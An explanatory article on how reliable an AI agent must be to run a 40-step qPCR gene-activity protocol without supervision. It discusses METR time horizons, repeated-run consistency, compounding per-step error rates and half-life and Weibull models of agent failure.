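# How reliable an AI agent should be before it runs a multi-step scientific protocol alone

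## Scientific protocols and what it means to delegate one to an AI agent

A scientific protocol is a written procedure for an experiment or an analysis. It lists the steps in order, with the quantities, times, temperatures and settings for each, in enough detail that another laboratory can repeat the work and compare results. The steps may be physical, such as pipetting, heating and weighing, or computational, such as cleaning data, fitting a model and computing a statistic. Many protocols include both.

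Until recently, a trained person did each step of a scientific protocol or programmed a machine to do it. AI agents, systems in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, now do some of this work, including planning protocols, controlling the robots that run them and analysing the results. A laboratory that uses an agent has to decide how closely to supervise it, which depends on how often the agent completes a whole protocol correctly and on what happens when it does not.

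### Measuring a gene's activity in 40 steps

Quantitative PCR, or qPCR, measures how much of a particular DNA sequence a sample contains. Bustin (2025), in *MIQE 2.0 and the Urgent Need to Rethink qPCR Standards*, calls it arguably the most common molecular tool in research and clinical laboratories. Biologists routinely use it to find out whether a drug makes cells use a certain gene more. An active gene produces RNA, so the biologist extracts RNA from treated and untreated cells, uses the enzyme reverse transcriptase to convert it into DNA (called cDNA), and then uses qPCR to measure the amount of cDNA from that gene.

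The reaction measures the amount of a target sequence by copying it. Each cycle of heating and cooling at best doubles the number of copies, so $N_0$ starting molecules become $N_0(1+E)^c$ after $c$ cycles, where the efficiency $E$ is 1 for perfect doubling. A dye or probe glows more brightly as the DNA accumulates, and the instrument records the cycle at which the glow passes a fixed brightness. A sample that started with more of the target reaches that brightness in fewer cycles. With perfect doubling, a sample that reaches it three cycles before another started with $2^3 = 8$ times as much of the target.

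Tubes never receive exactly the same amount of RNA, so the analyst divides each result by that of a reference gene, one whose activity the drug should leave alone. The number that goes into the paper is the fold change. Bustin, Ruijter and colleagues (2025), in *MIQE 2.0*, the main guidelines for qPCR, recommend calculating it as

$$\text{fold change} = \frac{\text{mean of (target / reference) in treated samples}}{\text{mean of (target / reference) in untreated samples}}$$

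Published protocols break this work into small instructions. *Protocol to study the contribution of biomechanics in osteoarthritis development* allots about five hours to RNA extraction, cDNA synthesis and qPCR, and its lettered sub-steps are as fine as "centrifuge for 15 seconds" and "discard the flow-through". At roughly that level of detail, an ordinary gene-activity measurement comes to 40 steps:

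| Steps | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | RNA extraction | Break open the cells, bind the RNA to a filter, wash it, release it, measure its purity |
| 15–21 | cDNA synthesis | Mix the RNA with reverse transcriptase, incubate, dilute the product |
| 22–33 | qPCR | Prepare standards and reagents, fill the plate with samples and controls, seal it, run the cycles |
| 34–40 | Analysis | Read the curves, inspect the controls, convert cycles into quantities, divide by the reference gene, report the fold change |

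Each step in a protocol depends on what the previous step produced. In *Protocol for a minigene splice assay using the pET01 vector*, the biologist adds chloroform to the broken cells, spins the tube for 15 minutes and must then see three layers, with the RNA only in the top one. If the layers look unclear, the instruction is to spin again or look for a missing ingredient. Continuing without fixing the problem would spoil every later step, however well the biologist did the rest. Machines add more rules about order. Hsu, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, point out that a single misplaced command can instruct a robot to put a plate into a device that is still closed.

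### Experimental controls

An experimental control is an extra measurement that should give a predictable result if the procedure has worked. If the control gives a different result, that is a reason to distrust the rest of the data.

In a no-template control, water or buffer replaces the sample, so nothing should amplify. If something does, DNA has contaminated the reagents or leaked from another well, and Bustin and colleagues warn that severe contamination can invalidate the entire run. A second control omits the reverse transcriptase, so any signal must come from leftover genomic DNA rather than RNA.

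A standard curve tests the measuring scale. The biologist dilutes a known quantity of DNA again and again, usually tenfold each time, and plots the cycle number against the logarithm of the amount. The slope of the line gives the efficiency, $E = 10^{-1/\text{slope}} - 1$, and perfect doubling gives a slope of −3.32. A replicate is a repeat of the same measurement. Several wells filled from one sample should agree, and their scatter shows how much of a difference could come from uneven pipetting. (Replicates on separate batches of cells answer another question, how much the biology itself varies.)

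No control covers everything. Three wells filled from one wrongly diluted tube will agree beautifully.

### Where errors get in

Suppose the drug raises the gene's activity eightfold and the reaction doubles perfectly. Here are three ways the 40-step protocol could still give a different result.

The first is a reused pipette tip. Tips are disposable so that traces of one sample do not end up in the next. If the robot's program takes the same tip from a treated sample to an untreated one, it mixes the two and shrinks the difference between them. If the tip then goes into the no-template control, that control shows a signal too. Either way, the program runs without an error message. For *AEGIS*, a system for checking robot protocols, Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026) collected eleven supposedly correct protocols from the tutorials and library of Opentrons, the maker of a widely used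 pipetting robot. Two of them contained a real tip-reuse bug.

A wrong dilution distorts the result through the standard curve. Suppose each tube should receive 10 microlitres of the previous one and 90 of water, a tenfold dilution, but the program adds only 70 of water. Each tube is then an eightfold dilution labelled as tenfold. The slope comes out at −3.0, the efficiency at an impossible 115 percent, and the eightfold change is reported as tenfold. Anyone who looks at the efficiency will catch that. But if the program adds 110 microlitres of water, the efficiency comes out at 90 percent, which is normal for a real assay, and the eightfold change is reported as 6.9-fold.

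The last error can occur entirely in the analysis. If the drug doubles expression of the reference gene used for normalization, the eightfold change appears as fourfold, even when every well was filled correctly and every control is clean. People make this mistake fairly often. Bustin lists the use of reference genes not shown to be stable among the persistent failures of published qPCR work. *Reporting quality of quantitative polymerase chain reaction (qPCR) methods in scientific publications* (Drude, Baselly and colleagues, 2026) also names unstable reference genes as a source of incorrect values. An agent that takes over the protocol inherits these hazards from human practice.

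### What an AI agent does with a protocol

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. In practice, the model receives a goal, picks an action, performs it with a tool or an instrument, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the model itself judges the task done.

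*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes how an agent built into laboratory-control software writes and revises a protocol. A scientist types a request. The agent looks up the available devices and writes the protocol as a graph, with arrows from each task to the tasks that need its output. A separate program then checks the graph for faults, such as a missing device or a setting out of range, and returns all the errors at once. The agent revises the graph until it passes or the agent reaches its limit on reasoning steps. In one test on a simulated laboratory, the agent wrote a protocol for mixing colours that left out the step of fetching a beaker.

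Agents do laboratory work mostly by writing code. For example, an agent can write the program that a liquid-handling robot follows to move a pipette over plates of small wells. In Hsu and colleagues' system, one agent gathers procedures from the web, and others draft a plan, criticise it and correct it. A model translates the plan into robot commands, which are tested in a simulated copy of the laboratory for collisions and steps in the wrong order. A pipetting robot, a robot arm and a plate sealer then carry out the commands without human intervention between steps. The team ran a qPCR amplification this way, which corresponds to much of the third stage in the table above. ProtoPilot, the system in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026), also turns plain-language requests into robot runs. In one run, it inoculated 96 wells with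 bacteria. All 96 turned cloudy, and the blank control wells stayed clear.

The robot itself may detect very little. According to Setty and colleagues, the Opentrons OT-2 ships without a sensor to show whether the tip drew up liquid, whereas machines costing $100,000 or more record the pressure in every pipetting channel.

An agent can also use a robot arm to operate instruments made for human hands. *LabApprentice* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs for an arm that poured liquids, carried dishes to a balance and set a hot plate by turning its knob while a camera read the display. After each experimental step, the agent had to log what it believed had happened, then check the relevant instrument and log the reading and a verdict. This procedure helped catch a mistake during a four-hour gel preparation, when the agent was proceeding as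 if the arm held a lid. Camera frames showed the lid on the bench, and the agent had the arm pick it up again.

The final stage of the example, the analysis, happens entirely in software, and an agent can do it by querying a database and running code, as Angelopoulos and colleagues' agent does. Researchers already delegate several of the analytical decisions in qPCR to the instrument's software, and *Quantification Revisited* (2026) criticizes them for trusting the numbers without question.

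### Degrees of delegation

There are many levels of autonomy between an agent that only gives advice and one that runs the laboratory alone. Scales for describing these levels are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operating undersea equipment. Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the role left to the person. The right-hand column applies their levels to the 40-step measurement.

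| Person's role | Division of work | In the qPCR example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person directs; the agent helps on request | The agent proposes dilution volumes and the biologist pipettes |
| Collaborator | Both plan and both act | The biologist extracts the RNA and the agent programs the robot to fill the plate |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise | The agent runs the protocol but asks which reference gene to use |
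| Approver | The agent acts alone except at set points | The agent stops for a go-ahead after the RNA purity reading and again before the plate runs |
| Observer | The agent acts alone; the person can only monitor | The agent delivers a fold change and the biologist can read the log |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to ask before every action, or let a mediocre one do a simple task alone. A laboratory therefore still has to decide how much to delegate, even as agents become more capable.

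Real arrangements mix the levels. Angelopoulos and colleagues let their agent read anything but require a person's approval for every operation that changes something. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, no one approved the individual steps, though an operator stood by to refill and exchange vessels and labelled the outcomes afterwards. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, runs overnight with nobody in the room. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that when a rack jams, the work halts and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. That arrangement suits a jam, but a wrong dilution would not trigger an alert.

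Delegation can also be partial in which decisions it covers. In *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) split an experiment into six decisions: bringing the specimen to the instrument, preparing it, choosing the next experiment, measuring, interpreting and confirming. They stress that these are not ordered levels. A laboratory might hand over all the pipetting and keep the choice of reference gene, or do the reverse. From here on, autonomous delegation means complete delegation, in which the agent carries the protocol from its start to a reported result and no person approves the steps between.

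### The question of 50 percent

A step is one instruction in the written protocol. The number of steps depends on how detailed the protocol is, since "seal the plate" can expand into several robot movements, but the example uses 40. The agent has done a step correctly only if what the protocol calls for actually happens. Xu and colleagues' review separates commanded from realized conditions for this reason. For example, a command to dispense 5 microlitres may leave 3 in the well.

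A run is one attempt at the whole protocol, and it succeeds only if the agent does all of it correctly. A check is any test, by an instrument, program, model or person, that determines whether a result is accepted. A no-template control on the plate becomes a check only when someone or something reads it and can reject the run. A threshold is the level of performance an agent must demonstrate before a laboratory delegates a specified protocol to it.

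The time horizon, the best-known measure of what agents can do, is the length of task that an agent is expected to complete half the time. Suppose an agent gets the 40-step measurement right in half of its runs. If it reports a fold change after every run and nothing checks the results, half of the reports come from faulty runs. If a perfect check screens the results, none of the reports come from faulty runs, and the laboratory loses only time and reagents. Actual checks fall between these extremes, so to decide whether the agent can run the protocol alone, a laboratory needs to know how often an accepted result is wrong as well as how often the agent succeeds.

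## What a 50 percent success rate measures

The time horizon comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it because models soon score near the top of ordinary benchmarks, and scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts very different tasks on a single scale, so one chart can show progress from 2019 onwards.

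### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks that take a person between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. The researchers timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average is.

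METR later enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. For 29 percent of them, METR has no valid human completion time and uses an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of METR's data by two Berkeley statisticians.

Next, an AI agent attempts every task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. Long tasks defeat agents more often than short ones, so the success rate falls as the human time rises. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to this decline, separately for each agent:

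$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task, and $p(t)$ is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds at it. Fitting the curve gives $\beta$, which describes how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 50 percent time horizon $h$, which is the task length at which the chance is 50 percent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of the task, though people often take them for the time an agent can work unattended. It adds that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

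### Other success rates from the same curve

Solving the equation for $t$ gives the horizon at any success rate $p$:

$$p\text{-horizon} = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For 80 percent, the bracketed term is $1/0.8 - 1 = 1/4$. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1 has an 80 percent horizon of $120 \times 1/4 = 30$ minutes. An agent with the same 50 percent horizon but a $\beta$ of 0.5 has an 80 percent horizon of $120 \times (1/4)^2 = 7.5$ minutes. Both would appear at the same height on METR's best-known chart, which plots the 50 percent horizon.

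Real agents show a similar gap. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures imply a $\beta$ of about 0.81. Extending the same curve to 95 percent gives a horizon of less than four minutes, although Kwa and colleagues caution that they have too few tasks to measure horizons at such high success rates with confidence. Across the models they tested, the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of just over one hour in a March 2026 analysis by METR.

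### Why METR uses 50 percent

The middle of the curve is the easiest part to estimate. At $p = 0.5$ the bracket in the formula equals 1, so $\beta$ drops out and an error in the slope does not directly affect the estimate. Runs near the middle are also the most informative. At the high end, agents with true success rates of 95 and 99 percent will both usually pass eight runs out of eight, so eight runs are too few to tell them apart.

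The 50 percent convention has a precedent in item response theory, the statistical method behind many school examinations. That method places a test-taker's ability at the difficulty where they have a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. Kwa and colleagues adapted it to track AI progress. The choice of success rate hardly matters for that purpose, because in their data the 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80 percent horizon every 204.

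Kwa and colleagues concluded from the 80 percent figures that models which sometimes succeed at difficult tasks cannot reliably do tasks of moderate length. They were not arguing for handing work to an agent that fails half the time.

A model's 50 percent horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

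### Three ways to succeed half the time

An agent can succeed in half of its runs on tasks of a certain length in different ways. It might always succeed at half of the tasks and always fail at the rest, or it might have an even chance at every task. It might also succeed reliably at some tasks, fail almost every time at others, and get mixed results on the rest.

Repeated runs separate them. Let $q$ be the chance of success on one particular task, and suppose that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one success in $k$ runs, which AI researchers call pass@k, is $1-(1-q)^k$. The chance that all $k$ runs succeed, pass^k, is $q^k$. Averaging over the tasks gives these results for five runs:

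| Pattern of success | Average per run | At least one of five | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of tasks always, half never | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |
| A third always, a third never, a third half the time | 50% | 66% | 34% |

METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's 50 percent time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

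The tendency toward all-or-nothing results extends beyond one model. Nguyen and Fithian examined sets of repeated runs from 26 AIs, with each set covering one AI on one task. If each run succeeded independently with the probability the curve predicts for a task of that length, about 60 percent of the sets would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83 percent. Much of the uncertainty in a 50 percent figure is therefore about which tasks an agent can do, and less is about chance differences between runs of the same task.

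That matters a great deal to a laboratory that runs the same 40-step protocol again and again, rather than a variety of tasks like those in METR's suite. If the agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, a few trial runs on samples with a known answer will show which it does on this protocol. If every run has a 50 percent chance of success, a successful trial does not change the odds for the next run. With the split into thirds in the bottom row, one correct run raises the chance that the next is correct from 50 to 83 percent, and five in a row raise it to about 98 percent.

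Those last two numbers overstate the agent's reliability, because "always" in METR's data means every time in a handful of attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 90 percent succeeds in six out of six attempts slightly more than half the time.

Repeating a run also helps less than it seems to if the agent makes the same mistake every time. In the qPCR example, an agent that picks an unstable reference gene in all five runs could return fold changes that agree closely but are all wrong.

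The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends on whether the user can identify and discard failed runs. A programmer with a good set of tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes, so one success is enough and pass@k is the relevant number. A biologist who does not know the true fold change can't use it to tell which of five runs is right. If every run goes into the laboratory's records, they all have to be right, so the relevant number is pass^k.

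### The figures in late 2026

By spring 2026 the best models were close to the limit of what METR's suite could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. The suite has very few long tasks, none over 30 hours, and the human completion times for many of them are estimates. An agent that passes nearly every task fails too few to show where its success rate would drop to half. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

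METR responded with an update on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well beyond the 16 hours at which the older suite stopped being reliable, so this figure rests on the new tasks.

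The growth rate of time horizons is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the human timings in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons changed far more. If METR's timed experts were systematically faster or slower than the typical expert, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. A shift of that size is tolerable in a forecast, but a laboratory deciding what to delegate this month needs to know the horizon itself.

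Another problem is that difficulty does not rise evenly with human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's assumption of a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a half-hour task is, on average, barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. The curve then climbs again, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that the same relation is not guaranteed to hold among longer tasks, where the newest measurements lie.

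### What the tasks leave out

METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, comes with clear instructions and has a result that a program can score. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

The 40-step qPCR protocol takes about five hours, but the five-hour point on an agent's curve would not give its success rate on the protocol, which is very different from these tasks. Part of the work happens at the bench. Choosing the reference gene requires knowledge of these particular cells that may not be in the instructions, and a program can't score the result because it doesn't have the correct fold change. A person also spends some of the five hours waiting for a centrifuge or for the PCR cycles to finish, which makes the protocol longer but not harder.

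Familiarity distorts the comparison in the other direction, because METR times people who are new to the task, much like a newly hired contractor. When Kwa and colleagues compared such contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same issues, and the agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. A task that takes an experienced biologist five hours could therefore correspond to a much longer task on METR's scale.

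Agents also do worse as the work gets less tidy. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for "messiness", with points for features such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that agents succeeded less often on messier tasks of the same length. METR later found that performance drops substantially when scoring considers overall quality and not only whether the work passes automatic tests. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

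Figures from inside AI companies also suggest that METR's time horizons don't carry over to the companies' own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, measured how coding agents perform in the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed three quarters of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. If METR's scale carried over, an agent with a horizon of a week should find two-to-four-hour tasks easy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that at 80 percent success, METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam projected these METR-style horizons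 from general benchmark scores rather than using METR's own measurements, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but the projections would have to be far off to account for the whole gap.

Even with better-chosen tasks, the curve would still only compare whole tasks of different lengths. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the curve does not reveal how the risk of failure changes from one stage to the next within a single task. Someone would need to know this to place a check halfway through a protocol.

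### Average success and reliability

Even a well-measured success rate is an average, and engineers who build aircraft or reactors ask for more than that. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts four properties from safety engineering into twelve measures for AI agents. The Princeton University team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that can browse the web and handle files, and on 26 tasks from the τ-bench benchmark in which an agent handles airline customers' requests.

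| Property | Question | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs end the same way, by the same path and at the same cost? | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | Does the agent still succeed when conditions change? | Five rewordings of each instruction, random tool faults, altered data formats |
| Predictability | Does the agent's confidence match its results? | The agent rates its own confidence after each task |
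| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how much harm follows? | A language model reviews the record of the run |

The measure of consistent outcomes is the average of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate on each task. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, and one with three successes scores 0.04. Over many runs, an agent that always solves half of its tasks and always fails the rest would score 1, and an agent with an even chance on every task would score 0, although both have a success rate of 50 percent. An agent that fails every run also scores 1, so the measure is only meaningful alongside the success rate.

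Accuracy rose a great deal over the 24 months between the oldest and newest models tested, but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low in every model, even with the deliberate randomness in the models' output turned off wherever the settings allowed. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, so pass@k was higher than pass^k. They tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order, which may be harmless in a web search but harmful in a laboratory protocol.

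More capable models were not reliably more consistent. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. Most models coped well with tool faults and changed formats, but simply rewording the instructions still made some perform worse. For those models, a test result from one wording of a protocol may not hold after a laboratory edits the text.

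The results on predictability are the most relevant to supervision. Recent models are better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80 percent confidence, they are right closer to 80 percent of the time. But a laboratory that hopes to inspect only the doubtful runs needs confidence scores that separate successful runs from failed ones, and calibration does not guarantee this. An agent that reports 50 percent confidence after every run and succeeds half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores do not help the laboratory choose which runs to inspect. Models' ability to separate successful runs from failed ones improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

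Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. Newer models broke fewer rules, and most violations were minor. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Web research and airline bookings differ greatly from laboratory work, and Rabanser and colleagues tried only one software setup for each benchmark, so the scores do not transfer to a scientific protocol. Their argument about autonomy still applies. A person who reviews each output can catch the agent's failures, they observe, but when an agent works alone, its failures take effect. They conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If such an agent measured the effects of ten drugs, with one run for each, and its errors were independent, all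 ten results would be correct only about 35 percent of the time.

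## How errors compound over many steps

An agent can do nearly every step of a protocol correctly and still report a wrong result, because one bad step may be enough to spoil the result. A longer protocol has more steps where this can happen.

### From one step to a whole protocol

Let $r_1$ be the chance that an agent does the first step correctly, $r_2$ the chance that it does the second correctly given that the first was correct, and so on. The chance that it does all $n$ steps correctly is the product

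$$P = r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n$$

If the steps are independent and each has the same reliability $r$, the probability that all $n$ steps succeed is $P = r^n$. Using $P$ as the protocol's success rate also assumes that nobody repairs errors.

Turning the formula round gives the step reliability that a protocol needs, $r = P^{1/n}$. For the 40-step gene-activity measurement:

| Runs that succeed | Reliability needed per step | Error rate per step |
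|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.3% | 1 in 58 |
| 80% | 99.44% | 1 in 180 |
| 90% | 99.74% | 1 in 380 |
| 99% | 99.975% | 1 in 4,000 |

An agent that succeeds in half its runs of a 40-step protocol does more than 98 percent of its steps correctly. To succeed in 99 percent of runs, it would have to make errors about 70 times less often. If it did 95 percent of steps correctly, it would finish only 13 percent of runs without an error. When errors are rare, the share of failed runs is close to the number of steps times the error rate per step, so an error rate of 0.025 percent over 40 steps makes about 1 percent of runs fail.

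Protocols also build on one another. If one protocol measures a fold change that determines which gene to study next, and three more protocols follow from that choice, all four have to succeed. If each succeeds 50 percent of the time, all four succeed $0.5^4$ of the time, or 6 percent. For all four to succeed half the time, each would need a success rate of 84 percent.

Per-step reliability means little without the size of the step. If someone rewrites the same 40 instructions as 200 robot commands, an agent that still completes half its runs will have a higher per-step reliability, 99.65 percent per command, even though it has not improved.

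The steps in a real protocol also vary in difficulty. Suppose 37 of the 40 steps are 99.9 percent reliable, but the other three (such as choosing the reference gene, judging the RNA layers and reading the controls) are only 80 percent reliable. The protocol then succeeds 49 percent of the time. Making the 37 easy steps perfect would raise this to 51 percent, while making the three hard steps 99 percent reliable would raise it to 94 percent.

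### A measured rate from three clinics

Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi (2026), in *GraphFlow*, apply the formula to a success rate from real use. GraphFlow is a system for running multi-step work from diagrams, which AI agents are meant to select and launch. In a year-long pilot at three clinics, an early version made 8,728 calls to create orders in the clinics' electronic health records, and 8,473 of them (97.08 percent) succeeded. Each run contained only one such call that counted towards the result, so the pilot did not observe compounding directly. Morris and colleagues calculate that if failures were independent, a workflow with five calls would succeed about 86 percent of the time, and one with ten calls about 74 percent. With 40 calls, the figure would be 31 percent.

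The failures were not independent, though. The success rate was 99 percent at a telemedicine practice, 100 percent at a family practice with only 102 runs, and 89 percent at a clinic inside a large organisation with complicated permissions. Applying the formula to each clinic separately and averaging the results, weighted by number of runs, gives a 54 percent chance of completing 40 calls instead of 31 percent. The clinic in the large organisation would almost never complete 40 calls, but the telemedicine practice, which had most of the runs, would do so about two thirds of the time.

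Many of the failures occurred because providers lacked permission to place orders in a department, or because patient records were duplicated or deleted. A provider who lacks permission for the first order probably lacks it for the tenth. If all the calls in a run succeeded or failed together, the success rate for whole runs would stay at 97 percent, however many calls each run contained.

For a given average error rate, more runs finish without errors when the errors cluster in the same runs. A laboratory whose pipette is out of calibration on some days will have a few disastrous runs and many clean ones. Calculating $r^n$ from the average reliability will underestimate the share of clean runs overall and greatly overestimate the chance of a clean run on the bad days.

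### Ord's half-life model

The same multiplication can run over time instead of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. Statisticians call the chance of failing at a given moment, after getting that far, the hazard rate. With a constant hazard, success declines like the radioactivity of a decaying isotope:

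$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of human length $t$, and the half-life $h$ is METR's 50 percent time horizon. Each further half-life halves the chance of success, and doubling a task's length squares that chance. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

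The horizon at any success rate $p$ is $h \log_2(1/p)$, where $h$ is the agent's half-life. The 80 percent horizon is therefore about a third of the 50 percent horizon, the 90 percent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a five-hour half-life would be 80 percent reliable on tasks of up to 97 minutes, but 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to 4.3 minutes.

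Ord calculated that if horizons doubled every seven months, as METR then estimated, the 99 percent horizon would reach a given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did. At the doubling time of 3.6 months reported for late 2026, the delay would be a little under two years.

In Ord's comparison, the half-life curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, would succeed half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80 percent of the time on 15-minute tasks. The second length is about a quarter of the first, while the half-life curve predicts about a third. Human success fell more slowly than the half-life curve predicts. People succeeded on about half of tasks that were an hour and a half long, and still succeeded on more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks. Ord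 suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve may combine results from people of different ability.

### Beyond 80 percent

The first serious objection to the half-life came from a re-analysis of the same data. Hamilton (2026) allowed the hazard to change with length, using a standard curve from survival analysis called the Weibull:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

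With $k = 1$, this is Ord's model. With $k$ below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the early part is less likely to fail later. Hamilton found $k$ below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but $k$ showed no trend.

This result persuaded Ord to drop the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), mainly because $k$ was significantly below 1 for every model. Agents do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50 percent horizon and worse on shorter tasks, where a laboratory that wants high reliability would be working.

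The average hazard can fall over time even if agents do not become more reliable as they work through a task. Ord noted in a footnote to the original paper that some tasks may be harder than others per minute. Agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the tasks they survive for a long time are mostly easy, and the average hazard falls even if it is constant within every task. The all-or-nothing pattern in METR's repeated runs fits this explanation. For a laboratory that runs the same protocol repeatedly, the hazard could still be constant, at a level that METR's average does not show.

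The choice of curve makes a large difference at high success rates. For the agent with the five-hour half-life, a logistic curve through the same 50 and 80 percent points gives a 99 percent horizon of 7 minutes instead of 4.3. The table shows the same comparison for GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon METR estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Curve | 80 percent horizon | 99 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
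| Constant hazard, through the 50 percent point only | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Logistic, through both points | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Weibull, through both points | 25 minutes | 14 seconds |

The gap widens when each curve is fitted to all the data. Ord reports that the Weibull curve then gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. Hamilton found that the Weibull fit seven models better and the logistic fit another seven better, and that the two curves nearly coincide at success rates between 20 and 80 percent. METR has 228 tasks, and Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000.

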